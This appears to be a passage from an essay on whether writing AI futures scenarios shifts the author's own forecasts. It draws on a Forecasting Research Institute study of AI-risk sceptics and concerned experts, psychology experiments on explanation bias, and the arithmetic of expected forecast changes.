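Forecasts also change without any scenario writing, and a study of AI risk provides a baseline for comparison. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, meaning generalists with excellent forecasting records, and all the concerned participants were experts in the field.

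For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for events that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Debate may not have caused even these small changes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that many participants attributed their changes to something else. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

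Still, if a scenario author reported that writing had moved their forecast from 25% to 20%, that change would be as large as the change in the concerned group's median over two months of argument and news. The study provides no comparable benchmark for AGI dates, where a shift of a few years can be major or minor depending on how uncertain the forecaster was.

The groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A long scenario is largely such an argument, so writing one may be most persuasive to people who already trust that kind of reasoning.

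### From short experiments to a year of writing

Probabilities changed much less in the AI risk study than in the baseball experiment. Eight weeks of debate and news multiplied the sceptics' median odds by 1.2 and the concerned participants' by 0.75, while a short written explanation multiplied the odds of an Expos win by 2.6. People who have argued about a subject for years have settled opinions and know many counterarguments, whereas the baseball fans had just spent 15 minutes reading about the teams. One afternoon of imagining fast AI progress is therefore unlikely to nearly double an experienced forecaster's probability.

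None of these experiments lasted close to a year. Hirt and Markman cite work by Anderson in which the extra confidence from explaining a theory was still there a week later. Returning to the same story every day for a year might strengthen the effect, or an author might come across so many problems and alternatives that the effect wears off.

Most authors also choose their own stories. If someone writes about the future they already expect, the bias will mainly make them more confident, and their median may not move. Lifland's position was more like the students', because the date in his story came from Kokotajlo. The experiments give a reason to expect that writing the story would pull his median towards 2027, but they can't show that it did.

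Publishing a forecast probably offers some protection. Hirt and Markman describe an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people expected the researchers to compare their judgements with an expert panel's, and expected to justify those judgements to other participants. These people didn't interpret evidence in favour of what they already believed. Scenario authors who show drafts to 100 reviewers and pay strangers to find mistakes have similar reasons to be careful. They also hear about alternatives they wouldn't have thought of, although the experiments suggest that the benefit comes from working out an alternative oneself.

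### When the steps don't fit

The best defence of scenario writing is that it can also lower a probability, as Kokotajlo has always claimed. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a path to it, so an event should come to seem less likely if the path is hard to imagine. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds found that imagining a disease could raise or lower people's estimates of their chance of catching it, depending on how easy the disease was to picture.

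The baseball experiment also suggests that writing doesn't make people believe just anything. Fans who had to explain a Marlins win ranked the team 6.9 out of seven on average, compared with 6.8 among fans who had explained nothing. Writing down reasons for a win didn't make it seem more likely, presumably because the reasons were so poor.

But how easy an event is to imagine is an unreliable guide to how likely it is. Because there are so many films about robot uprisings, they are easier to picture than a slow change in how companies organise research, even if the slow change is more likely. So the *AI 2027* team's failure to write a realistic long slowdown doesn't by itself mean that one is unlikely.

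If writing a scenario can either raise or lower a forecast, the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to zero. A forecaster might give an outcome a 20% chance before trying to write a path to it. If she thinks she has an even chance of succeeding, and success would raise her forecast to 30%, then failure has to lower it to 10%. Otherwise she should already have a different forecast. If she writes well enough to expect success nine times out of ten, and failure would still lower her forecast to about 10%, success should raise it only to about 21%.

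Writing a scenario is most likely to improve a forecast when it gives the author a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the story. The *Plan A* team learned that someone would have to start building verification technology a year or two before a treaty, a claim people can check without reading the scenario. The baseball fans learned nothing comparable, because they had only rearranged facts already in front of them. An author who can say only that the outcome now feels more plausible is in much the same position, and should try explaining a different outcome before publishing a new forecast.
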